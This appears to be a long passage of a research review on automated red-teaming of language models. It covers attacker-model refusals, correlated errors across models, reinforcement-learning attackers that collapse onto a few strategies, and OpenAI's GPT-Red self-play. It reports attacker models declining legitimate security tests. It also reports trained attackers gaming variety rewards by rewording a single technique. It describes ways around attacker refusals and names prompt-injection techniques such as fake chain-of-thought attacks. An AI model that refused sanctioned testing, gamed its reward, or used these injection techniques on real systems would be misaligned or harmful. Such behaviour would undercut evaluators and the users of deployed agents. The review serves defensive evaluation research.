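In preliminary tests for *ADVERSA* (2026), GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. *ATTCK-R* (2026) reports that most of the instruction-tuned models tried as attackers refused. One of them, Llama 3.3 70B, sometimes declined outright, which broke the required output format and stopped the search. At other times it filled in the format correctly but wrote no real attack, and the attacker and target then had a long conversation without any jailbreak attempt. Outright refusals are easy to spot in a log, but empty attacks are worse for an evaluation because a program will count them as failed attempts, making the target look robust.

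Uneven refusals distort comparisons between subjects. Suppose a target is equally weak on fraud and self-harm, so that each genuine attack has a 5% chance of working. The attacker model refuses 5% of the time on fraud and 95% of the time on self-harm. Out of 100 attempts, about 95 on fraud are genuine but only about five on self-harm. The chance of at least one success is then

- fraud: 1 − 0.95^95 ≈ 99%
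- self-harm: 1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23%

In Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda of the security firm Dreadnode said the model running the firm's testing agent sometimes refused legitimate tests. According to the article, highly aligned models decline such work on self-harm and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Dreadnode therefore used a Kimi model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI as the attacker. The firm's paper, *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), lists the same model as the judge for all 68 goals.

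Other evaluators solve the problem similarly. *ATTCK-R* ended up using only Qwen3 models as attackers. Panfilov and colleagues note that earlier studies usually chose models with little safety training, such as Vicuna and Mixtral, for this reason. If many evaluators use the same few permissive models, the most sensitive subjects will be tested with the least variety of attackers, even though correlated blind spots would do the most harm there.

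Fine-tuning an attacker to remove its refusals widens the choice of models, though it can introduce other faults. The replacement attacker in *ADVERSA*, a Llama model trained on single-message attacks, drifted off its goal in longer conversations and still sometimes refused. Rewording the attacker's instructions is easier. Erdem's instructions described the work as an authorised security test, and the program repeated this if a model objected early on. No model kept refusing after that reminder in any of the 400 runs, although the same wording may be less effective for a request about self-harm. At a minimum, an evaluator can report the number of genuine attacks for each subject alongside the success rate.

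### The missing experiment

Measuring the attacker prior properly would require testing several families of attacker model with each of several search algorithms and comparing what each combination finds. Four families and four searches, with five runs per combination, would make 80 runs against one target. The attackers should have similar MMLU-Pro scores, since Panfilov and colleagues found that capability has a strong effect, and should get the goal but no list of suggested techniques. Each search should use its full budget instead of stopping at the first success. People who don't know which attacker wrote each attack should check the successes and label their techniques.

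For two runs that find sets of techniques *A* and *B*, a simple measure of overlap is the number found by both divided by the number found by either:

*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

If two runs each find 20 of the 34 techniques and have 15 in common, *J* is 15/25, or 60%. Two random selections of 20 would share about 12, an overlap of about 42%, so the analysis has to compare each figure with the overlap expected by chance. It also needs the repeated runs to show how much the same attacker's results overlap from one run to the next.

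Different explanations for shared blind spots predict different patterns of overlap:

| Runs compared | If the attacker prior dominates | If the search dominates | If the difficulty of the weaknesses dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same attacker, same search | High | High | High |
| Same attacker, different search | High | Low | High |
| Different attacker, same search | Low | High | High |
| Different attacker, different search | Low | Low | High |

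The results would probably be a mixture, but the design would show how large each part is. Adding a second model from one of the families would show whether models from the same family overlap more than models from different families. Half of the runs could use attackers whose refusals haven't been removed, to measure how much of the difference comes from refusals alone.

Eighty runs, each with 100 goals and 100 attempts per goal, would take 800,000 calls to the target. *Fair ASR* allowed for up to 2.1 million calls across two attackers, seven searches, five targets and 300 requests, so the experiment would not be unusually large. The extra expense would be in labelling, which could begin with a random sample of successes from each run.

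## Evidence that different language models share errors and habits

Nobody has run that experiment yet, so the best evidence on how much two attacker models differ comes from research outside security. Researchers have compared language models' mistakes on exams, their verdicts as judges, their answers to open-ended requests, and the changes they make when rewriting programs. On most of these tasks, models from different companies resemble one another more than independent models would.

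### Sharing the same wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the published answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, the researchers looked only at questions both got wrong, because good models often agree simply by being right. On Helm, the two models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong options. On the other leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

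This agreement was higher between models from the same company, by about seven percentage points on the larger leaderboard and two on Helm. Pairs of accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they had different developers and designs.

Models may agree on wrong answers more often than chance simply because some wrong options are tempting to anyone who half-understands the question. Unrelated human test-takers would do so too. The multiple-choice format can also create patterns. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, studied 24 models and found that the largest shared pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, but this pattern depended on one very small model.

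Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure called CAPA that corrects for accuracy:

κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

Here *c*_obs is the probability that two models choose the same option, and *c*_exp is what it would be for two unrelated models with the same accuracies. Suppose two models choose the same option on 90% of four-option questions. Then κ is 0.85 if each model is right half the time (*c*_exp = 33%), but only 0.46 if each is right 90% of the time (*c*_exp = 81%).

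Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so question difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend. Evaluators have good reason to choose capable attackers, but if the trend carries over to writing attacks, the attackers with the highest success rates will also be the most alike.

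### Whether a different developer helps

Studies of language models as judges show how much independent information a second or third model adds. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth roughly

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The comparable figures for human annotators on three datasets were between 4.0 and 5.8. Kohli also grouped the items by how much people disagreed about them, and this measure of difficulty explained no more than about a third of the panel's lost accuracy on any dataset. But an item can be easy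 for people and hard for every language model, so difficulty may explain more than that.

The newest models seem to be no more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Across six frontier judges, the average correlation was 0.42 between models from different providers and 0.40 among three Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between the frontier judges and five small open models. Adding the small models to the six frontier judges raised the panel's equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

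Small, unusual models may be even more useful as attackers than as judges. A panel of judges takes a vote, so weak members can outvote a strong one that is right. In a red-teaming exercise, any attacker's success counts, so a weak attacker that finds two unusual weaknesses still adds to the results, and its failures only use up attempts.

Other results are mixed on how much a model's family affects the errors it makes. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels. Error correlations averaged 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, so changing the family made errors less alike than changing the prompt did. But in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma judge and a large Qwen judge made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did.

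Claude and Gemini can look independent on one task and closely matched on another. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.12 between them over 62 tasks, compared with an average of 0.90 among a group of other models. On 568 forecasting questions in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the correlation between Claude and Gemini was 0.74. Forecasting probably exaggerates the similarity, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. Still, an evaluator who wants a second attacker that differs from the first would do better to measure the difference on attacks than to rely on the developer's name.

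### Similar ideas in open-ended writing

Writing an attack is more like creative writing than taking an exam. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 responses per model to each. They converted the responses to vectors and measured their similarity, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, a single model's responses to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, while randomly paired responses to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Jiang and colleagues describe this as *mode collapse*, the narrowing of a trained model's outputs to a few repeated patterns.

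Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request will score far higher on similarity than answers to unrelated requests. In their data, responses that answered the same request with different ideas had a median similarity of about 0.7. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of same-request pairs in the original study. The effect is therefore real, but much smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests. Neither study has a human baseline, so it is unclear whether people's answers would have varied more.

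Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time. Of the 750 responses, 80.5% compared time to a river. The rest contained 36 other comparisons, 26 of which appeared only in responses that offered several metaphors. If attacks follow the same pattern, an attacker model will use one or two techniques most of the time and many others rarely, and asking it for a list may produce more of the rare ones.

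In tests on 12 topics, the best rewordings of the request cut the most common idea's share of classifiable responses from 48% to about 35%, but did not significantly increase the number of different ideas. An instruction to be original might therefore stop an attacker model from overusing its most common technique, but add few new ones.

### How far rewriting moves away from the starting point

Search loops depend on rewriting. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) tested what repeated rewriting does without selection. They gave a language model a short program for steering an agent around a grid and asked for a changed version, then a change to that version, and so on for 300 steps. At each step, they showed the model only the current program and accepted any valid change. They counted distinct programs and distinct *structures*, treating programs as having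 the same structure if they differed only in details such as whether the agent turns left or right.

For comparison, an ordinary random operator replaced part of the program with randomly generated code. The other rows show results for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with four instructions, each averaged over 30 runs.

| How the program was changed | Distinct programs | Distinct structures |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | about 270 | about 143 |
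| "Exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| "Slightly restructured" | 44 | 16 |
| "Minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| "A small mutation" | 52 | 1.7 |

Most instructions gave results like those in the lower rows. Across 50 instructions and three starting programs, 87% of the runs visited fewer than 20 structures. Some of these instructions asked for small changes, which partly explains why the runs stayed close to the original program. But Gurkan and colleagues found that instructions with similar meanings could produce very different results, so it is hard to predict whether a mutation operator will explore many structures.

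The choice of model also made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs, all with the same structure, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs with 225 structures. Each model had only one run per instruction, but the models ranked in much the same order across instructions.

The most encouraging evidence for mixing models comes from *DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026). Its search used language models to write programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another in a simulated computer. The search filled a grid with programs that behave differently, much as Rainbow Teaming fills a grid with attacks. With the same total number of model calls, one model alone filled 63.0% of the cells, four linked copies of one model filled 59.0%, and a mixed group of two GPT and two Claude models filled 80.6%. When one model in the mixed group received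 another's best program, that program landed in an empty cell 42% to 48% of the time, compared with 9% to 35% among copies. The experiment had few runs and tested only this game, but it measured how much a search covers, which is more relevant to attackers than exam errors are.

*ShinkaEvolve* (2025) uses a mix of models and adds another safeguard. It compares each new program with the whole archive, whereas Rainbow Teaming compares each new candidate only with its parent. If the archive already holds a very similar program, it asks a model whether the new one is meaningfully different.

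### Why models might be alike

One suspected cause is overlapping training data. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) examined two groups of open models whose developers released versions from successive stages of training. Responses were already very similar after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to answer requests, and later preference training and reinforcement learning added only a little similarity. Similarity scores are weak evidence for this, given Schaeffer and colleagues' objection, but Fortier and colleagues also counted ideas directly. They trained a Llama model on about a thousand examples that included a single metaphor for each of five topics. When the metaphor used a comparison the model already tended to make, that comparison appeared in 48% to 92% of its outputs. When the metaphor compared time to a sandwich, or hope to ice cream,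 the model did not adopt it. They conclude that instruction tuning mostly brings out preferences from earlier training on large amounts of text.

Preference training may narrow a model further. People who rate responses tend to prefer typical ones even when the alternatives are equally correct, so even a reward that captured their ratings perfectly would favour conventional answers, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) explains. The same paper found that some fine-tuned models are too varied. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) also attributes more of the narrowing to later training than Fortier and colleagues do. The models it tested picked the same option in more than 94% of calls when asked to choose evenly between options, which the paper attributes to training after the base model.

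Preference-type training does not by itself explain why frontier judges share errors. Hossain and colleagues gave three small models a short course of reinforcement learning, far less than a frontier model gets, and the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15.

Models may also learn from one another's outputs. Jiang and colleagues list this as a possible explanation but could not test it, because developers keep their training data secret. Kim and colleagues found one pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, that gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no public link between the two models.

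The causes of shared habits affect which models make good attackers. If the habits come mainly from pretraining, removing an attacker model's refusals will make it write more attacks, but not necessarily new kinds of attacks.

### From similar answers to shared blind spots

This evidence makes it plausible that attacker models miss the same attacks, but doesn't prove it. Wrong exam answers that two models share are different from attacks that neither model tries, and averages reveal little about the latter. Suppose two attacker models write the same mix of attacks, except that one encodes the request once in a hundred attempts and the other once in a million. Any average measure of similarity would be close to its maximum, yet only the first model is likely to try encoding within a few hundred attempts. Two models can also favour very different attacks while neither ever uses encoding.

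Feedback from the target makes it even harder to predict from attackers' first proposals whether their later attacks will be similar. Two similar attackers may first succeed with different techniques, and a loop that builds on success will then make their attacks diverge. But if one technique works much better than the rest, feedback can lead attackers with different habits to converge on it. Similar first proposals are therefore most worrying when feedback is scarce, as it is against a robust target that refuses nearly everything.

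Evaluators can check part of this without sending any attacks to a target. They could ask each candidate attacker model for several hundred first attacks on the same goals, label the techniques, and look for rare ones that only one model uses. This would identify pairs of models worth testing together, but it would not show what the models find after feedback.

### When the judge is similar too

Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. After controlling for accuracy, they found that every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the test and the small Qwen model 41%. According to Kim and colleagues, this can happen because a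 judge accepts a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake.

In a search loop, the judge scores the target's replies, so these results apply most directly when the judge resembles the target. If both models have learned the same chemistry error, the judge may count useless instructions as a successful jailbreak.

A judge that resembles the attacker model might instead miss successes from techniques the attacker rarely proposes. Suppose the attacker uses a technique once in a thousand attempts and it always works. If the judge recognises 90% of these successes, the search has a 50% chance of recording at least one within about 770 attempts, compared with about 2,300 attempts if the judge recognises 30%. Until it records one, the search has no success with that technique to build on. None of these studies measured whether judges from the attacker's family have such gaps.

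Picking a judge from another company may not help much, since Hossain and colleagues found that models from different providers shared about as much error as models from the same provider. They recommend measuring the shared error on a small human-labelled sample, and their methods needed about 100 labels. For attacks, that sample should include successes from techniques the attacker seldom uses, and human testers may have to supply them.

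## Training runs in which attackers narrow to a few strategies

In loops such as PAIR and TAP, the attacker model never changes, so it keeps the same habits however long the search runs. Reinforcement learning updates the attacker, which might move it away from the strategies it initially favored or might replace a broad set of habits with a narrow one. The latter happened in 2022 to Perez and colleagues' attacker, which kept generating questions about being invisible. Recent training runs use better algorithms and much stronger models, but most still narrow to a few strategies.

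### How one success becomes a habit

Most of these runs use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The attacker model writes a group of attacks on the same goal, the target answers each one, and a judge gives every attack a reward *r*, usually 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Each attack then gets an *advantage*:

*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the rewards in the group. A training step makes the text of attacks with a positive advantage more likely and that of attacks with a negative advantage less likely, with a larger change when the advantage is further from zero.

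Suppose the attacker writes 16 attacks, of which 12 use role-play and four claim authority. Each technique works on this target about once in 16 attempts. One attack succeeds, and it happens to be a role-play.

| Attacks | Number | Advantage of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play that succeeded | 1 | +3.87 | +3.87 |
| Role-play that failed | 11 | −0.26 | −2.84 |
| Claims of authority that failed | 4 | −0.26 | −1.03 |

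The total is +1.03 for role-play and −1.03 for authority, so the next group will probably contain more role-play, even though role-play works no better. If an authority claim had succeeded by luck instead, the push would have favoured authority and been three times as strong. The formula therefore doesn't favour common techniques on average. But each push changes what the attacker writes next, and a technique whose probability drifts close to zero seldom comes back, because the attacker rarely writes it and only techniques it writes get a push.

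If a share *p* of the group succeeds, each success has an advantage of √((1 − *p*)/*p*). This is 3.87 when one attack in 16 works and only 1 when half of them do, so training reinforces rare successes most strongly. When all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing. Late in training, failures become rare and have the largest effect. If 15 of 16 attacks succeed, the one failure has an advantage of −3.87, which makes the attacker much less likely to repeat what it tried there.

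### RL-Hammer: one pattern for every goal

To get round the lack of early successes against robust targets, which CtH's designers also faced, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, trained the attacker against an easy target and a robust one at the same time. Their method, RL-Hammer, starts from Llama 3.1 8B and trains it to write prompt injections for agents. A program checks whether the agent calls the tool the attacker wanted, with the right details. The reward is then

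- 1 if the attack works on both targets
- α if it works only on the robust one
- 1 − α if it works only on the easy one
- 0 if it works on neither, or is in the wrong format

where α is a weight between 0 and 1. Early successes on the easy target give the attacker something to learn from, and some of what it learns also works on the robust target. Before training, the Llama model broke GPT-4o on none of 100 held-out goals. After training against Llama alone it still broke none, but after training against Llama and GPT-4o together it broke 98%. Across the models that Wen and colleagues trained attackers against, success rates ranged from 72% for GPT-5 to 100% for the small Llama model.

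Wen and colleagues also removed the KL penalty, a standard part of GRPO that keeps a model close to its starting point. Even a small penalty noticeably lowered the attacker's rewards. Without it, the attacker can move further from its starting point, but there is also less to stop it from narrowing to a few strategies.

Each attacker tended to settle on a single pattern and use it for every goal. In one case, the pattern was a fixed opening and a fixed ending around the attacker's request, and Wen and colleagues note that a person could add these by hand without the attacker model. Runs that differed only in their random seed could settle on different patterns, such as a polite, deferential one or a commanding one. Chance early successes would produce such differences. Training several attackers from different seeds might recover some of the variety that a single attacker lacks, though Wen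 and colleagues did not count how many patterns appeared.

The trained attackers also worked mainly on the models they were trained against. The one trained against Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 83% of the time on that model and 2% on GPT-4o. The one trained against GPT-4o succeeded 98% of the time on that model and never on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A developer who tests a model with an attacker trained against someone else's can therefore get a very low success rate, even when the same training method would produce an attacker that breaks the developer's model.

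### Rewards for being different

Wen and colleagues then rewarded the attacker for variety as well as success. They tried four measures of how similar its attacks were to one another, and the table includes three of them. Lower numbers mean more variety.

| Variety reward | Word overlap | Similarity of embeddings | Similarity according to GPT-4o-mini | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
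| For low word overlap | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| For distant embeddings | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| For a low GPT-4o-mini score | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |

By these numbers, the attacker became far more varied and succeeded almost as often, but when the researchers read the attacks, they found that it had mostly learned to exploit the measures of variety. It changed capitalization and swapped words when rewarded for low word overlap, and it put an irrelevant question before the same injection when rewarded for distant embeddings (the vectors that represent a text's content).

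The third row shows that a second measure of variety can miss a lack of change in strategy. GPT-4o-mini, which took no part in that training run, scored the attacks at 0.01, meaning almost completely different from one another. It took a person to notice that the strategy hadn't changed. Training can also reward a change of strategy directly, as PIPETTE does, but the attacker can then exploit the errors of whatever model labels the strategies.

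### PISmith: keeping the search open for longer

In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) traced the failure of ordinary GRPO against strong defences to two causes. First, the attacker overfits to its few early successes, and its *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable its next word is, collapses before it finds a strategy that works widely. Second, even when the attacker keeps exploring, its many failures outweigh its few successes in each update.

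PISmith's reward is simply 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and it needs no easy target. It adds a bonus for entropy that switches on only when entropy falls below a set level, since a constant bonus would push the attacker towards gibberish. The bonus is largest when hardly any attacks are working. PISmith also multiplies the advantage of each success by

γ = 1 + (γ_max − 1)(τ − r̄)/τ

whenever the average reward r̄ is below a threshold τ. If γ_max is 5 and the average reward is half the threshold, each success counts three times as much as usual. Above the threshold, the multiplier is 1.

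The main test was against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a Meta model trained to resist injections, on 13 sets of tasks.

| Training method | Average ASR, one attempt |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 5% |
| GRPO with extra weight on rare successes | 9% |
| GRPO with the entropy bonus | 57% |
| PISmith (both) | 87% |
| RL-Hammer | 48% |

The entropy bonus helped much more than the extra weight did alone. Losing variety too early therefore reduces an attacker's success rate as well as its coverage, so even a developer who cares only about the success rate has a reason to prevent it.

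The finished attacker may still use only a few techniques. Entropy measures how unpredictable the wording is, so an attacker can earn the bonus by rephrasing one technique in many ways, much as RL-Hammer's attacker earned the rewards for variety. The extra weight also makes the attacker more likely to keep repeating an early success, and the bonus weakens once attacks begin to work. Yin and colleagues measured success rates and how useful each defended model remained, but not the range of techniques used.

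Researchers have also dealt with scarce rewards in other ways. Chen, Zhang and Tramer, in *Learning to Inject*, use a learned reward that compares candidate attacks, because randomly sampled ones almost never succeed. At NVIDIA, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, give a small reward for a well-formed attack that fails and a large one for an attack that works. They add variety through the attacker's instructions instead of its reward. A large Qwen model writes specific examples of each goal and ways to disguise it, and the researchers combine these into 36,220 training prompts. This prevents the attacker from concentrating on one easy goal, but the range of disguises in its training depends on what the Qwen model generates.

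Researchers also reuse these recipes across evaluations. *Heads of Security* (2026), a paper on a new defence, uses RL-Hammer to attack GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.6-Luna. Its attackers start from the same Llama model as the original RL-Hammer attackers and train on 310 cases from the same benchmark. Reusing a public recipe makes results easier to compare, but if several defences pass such a test, they may all have withstood the same few attack patterns. Varying the seed or starting from a different model would help.

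### Two studies of attackers and defenders trained together

An attacker can keep using one successful technique indefinitely against a fixed target. If the target also learns, old attacks should stop working and the attacker should have to find new ones. In November 2026, Chris Tava of Microsoft published two studies of what happens to the variety of attacks when the target learns too.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tried to reproduce a loss of variety in attacks reported by an earlier study called AdvGRPO. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the defender was Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. In each round, the attacker wrote 16 jailbreaks for each of 96 harmful requests, the defender answered, and a classifier marked each answer as a success or a failure. The attacker's instructions named no strategies, so it chose its own. After every two attacker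 updates, Tava trained the defender to refuse a sample of the attacks that had worked. Each of the three runs had 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates.

To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks on each of 26 other requests after every update. *Attack diversity retention* (ADR) is then

ADR = Σ *d*(now) / Σ *d*(start)

where *d* is the average distance between the embeddings of attacks on the same request, and the sums run over the requests. An ADR of 1 means that the attacks are as spread out as they were before training, and 0.75 means that they have lost a quarter of their spread.

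At the final check, ADR was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in the three runs. The first attack worked on 0–4% of requests at the start of training and 58–85% by the final check. In two of the runs, variety rose well above its starting level in the first few updates, to 1.41 and 1.66, before falling. An evaluator who checked only those early updates would have concluded that training makes attackers more varied.

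The mix of techniques also changed. Hypothetical framing rose from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three, according to automatic labels, while requests to put the content into another form, such as a translation or a list, fell from 53% to 16%. Obfuscation made up 0.1% of the late successes, and claims of authority almost none. In the *AutoPI* audit, by contrast, more than 99% of the successes of CtH, another attacker trained by reinforcement learning, contained a claim of authority. Tava's labels allow only one technique per attack, so they may miss some claims of authority, and CtH wrote injections, not jailbreaks. Still, the two attackers relied on very different techniques, so one could plausibly cover some that the other rarely uses.

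Some of the fall in ADR is a measurement effect, because the attacks grew longer during training and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. Correcting for length raised the final figures to 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. Tava also decided when to stop after seeing some of the results, which can make the statistical intervals seem more reliable than they are. ADR still declined despite these two problems, but the size of the decline is uncertain.

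### Which part of the loop does the narrowing

In a second study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) looked for the cause. Tava ran three versions of the training once each, all from the same seed, and reanalysed the 72 attacker updates from the first study.

| Version | ADR after 12 updates | ADR after 24 updates | Attacks that worked after 24 updates |
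|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker and defender trained together | 0.891 | 0.552 | 84% |
| Defender frozen | 0.496 | 0.519 | 67% |
| Trained together, attacker learning at half speed | 0.995 | 0.705 | 53% |

With a frozen defender, the attacker narrowed sooner. With a defender that learned, it narrowed about six updates later but ended in almost the same place. Tava compared six possible causes:

| Possible cause | What the records show | Tava's assessment |
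|---|---|---|
| The defender blocks older attacks, leaving fewer that work | The attacker narrowed sooner when the defender was frozen | Not required; defender updates delay narrowing |
| Some attacks work more often for reasons unrelated to training | Attacks resembling earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often, in every version | Present, source unknown |
| The reward reinforces whatever has just succeeded | Successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general in all 72 earlier updates | Likely origin, not tested directly |
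| Each update uses at most 512 attacks, perhaps a skewed sample | The sample closely matched the full set | Ruled out |
| A few very large updates push the attacker into a corner | The half-speed attacker had only small updates and still lost about 30% of its spread | Ruled out as the main cause |
| The measure reacts to something other than variety | Correcting for length removed part of the decline | Contributes |

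Tava concludes that narrowing probably begins because the reward counts only success, so the group-relative advantage produces updates that favour whatever has worked. Some attacks succeed slightly more often than others, and the updates shift the attacker towards them.

The difference in success rates doesn't have to be large for an attacker to narrow to a few strategies. In the version that trained both models, between 83% and 88% of the attacks eventually began with the same four words. Over the last six updates, attacks with that opening worked 62% of the time, while the others, which the attacker had largely stopped using, still worked 52% of the time. In a simple model of selection where each update multiplies a technique's share by its success rate, if two techniques with these success rates started out equally common, one would be nearly 70 times as common as the other after 24 updates.

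The advantages in this run followed the pattern of the worked example. Around updates 9 to 14, attacks with the common opening had positive advantages on average. From update 17, their average advantage was near zero because success had become normal, while other attacks had clearly negative advantages. So the updates first pushed the attacker towards the common opening and then away from other attacks.

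Measuring overlap in wording would not have revealed any of this, because the attacks shared few three-word sequences at the beginning of training and just as few at the end, even though their openings and embeddings had converged. RL-Hammer's attacker had kept its strategy and changed its wording because it was rewarded for doing so. The same thing happened in Tava's runs without any reward for variety.

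The evidence that the reward is the cause is still circumstantial. Tava did not run the obvious test of changing the reward, and did not measure whether an update made particular successful attacks more likely. In the three earlier runs, how overrepresented a technique was among successful attacks hardly predicted whether the attacker used it more in the next round. Two of the versions had identical settings for the first two updates yet already differed by 0.16 in ADR, so one run of each can't establish the exact delay. The defender was also trained only lightly, about 12 small steps at a time, and one that adapted faster might have made the attacker keep changing strategies.

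### GPT-Red

OpenAI has tested a much larger version of that idea. GPT-Red, which the company announced in July 2026, starts from the weights of GPT-5.5, at the time its best model. Its training used roughly as much computing as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent production models, which makes it the largest published training run devoted to safety. The method is *self-play*, in which the attacker and a group of defenders train against each other:

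1. The program picks a defender, an ordinary task such as searching a company's files, a goal for the attacker, and one place where the attacker may write, such as a single search result.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, sees how the defender responded, and revises it. It then submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks give a reward of zero to any attack that breaks the rules, for example by changing text a real outsider couldn't reach.
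4. The program plants the attack and lets the defender continue. GPT-Red gets a reward if the attack works, and the defender gets one for resisting it and finishing the task.
5. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

In OpenAI's preliminary self-play runs with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies, as in the smaller studies. Training only the attacker also made collapse more likely and produced attackers that did worse against defenders they hadn't trained against. Adding many defenders, especially ones robust to different kinds of attack, gave the attacker an incentive to look for each one's particular weaknesses.

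To check this, the researchers trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders and replayed the attacks it had found for each one against the other eight. Many did not transfer, so OpenAI concludes that the attacker had found different strategies for different models.

Early in self-play training, the attacker mostly wrote blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions. Later it began to write text that imitates the defender's private reasoning, so that the defender treats the planted text as its own reasoning and acts on it. OpenAI calls this a fake chain-of-thought attack. According to OpenAI's announcement, it worked on a wide range of models and succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. Another research group independently found the technique at about the same time.

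To test GPT-Red outside its training tasks, OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios of a 2025 public competition in indirect prompt injection, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red broke 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human competitors. An untrained GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to submit an attack without trying it first, and much better when it could query the target. OpenAI says in a footnote that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, because people may find new scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red does not consider.

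### What GPT-Red did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI then used GPT-Red to write injections for the training of GPT-5.6. It had already used weaker precursors on earlier models, beginning with GPT-5.2 according to its paper and GPT-5.3 according to its announcement. The results for GPT-5.6 are impressive:

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red attacking it in the rebuilt competition | Below 4% ASR |
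| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% succeeded (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| Strong attacks and kinds of task held back from training | Resisted more than 50%, and up to 89% |
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition, replayed | Resisted all of them |

OpenAI also found that the new model failed one-sixth as often as its best model from four months earlier on its hardest benchmark for direct injection, and found no loss of general ability.

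The held-back attacks are a demanding test of GPT-5.6. OpenAI ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept one set of tasks in each area, and the whole area of coding agents, out of training. These precautions show that GPT-5.6 did not just memorise its training attacks, but they can't show how well it resists a technique that GPT-Red never writes, because that technique would be missing from both halves.

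The human-written attacks are a better check on that, but they are fixed and predate GPT-5.6. CAISI's hijacking tests showed that fixed attacks can make a model look much more secure than it is.

### Do many defenders force many kinds of attack?

OpenAI argues that as defenders become more robust, the attacker has to find stronger and more diverse attacks, and that scale makes this work. The first claim is sound within limits, since an attacker can't keep earning rewards from a technique that no longer works. OpenAI saw the attacker's success rate dip when defenders learned to resist a strategy and recover when the attacker found another. Results from PISmith give some support to the claim about scale, because adding a second environment to its training raised its single-attempt success on AgentDojo against GPT-5-nano from 24% to 52%.

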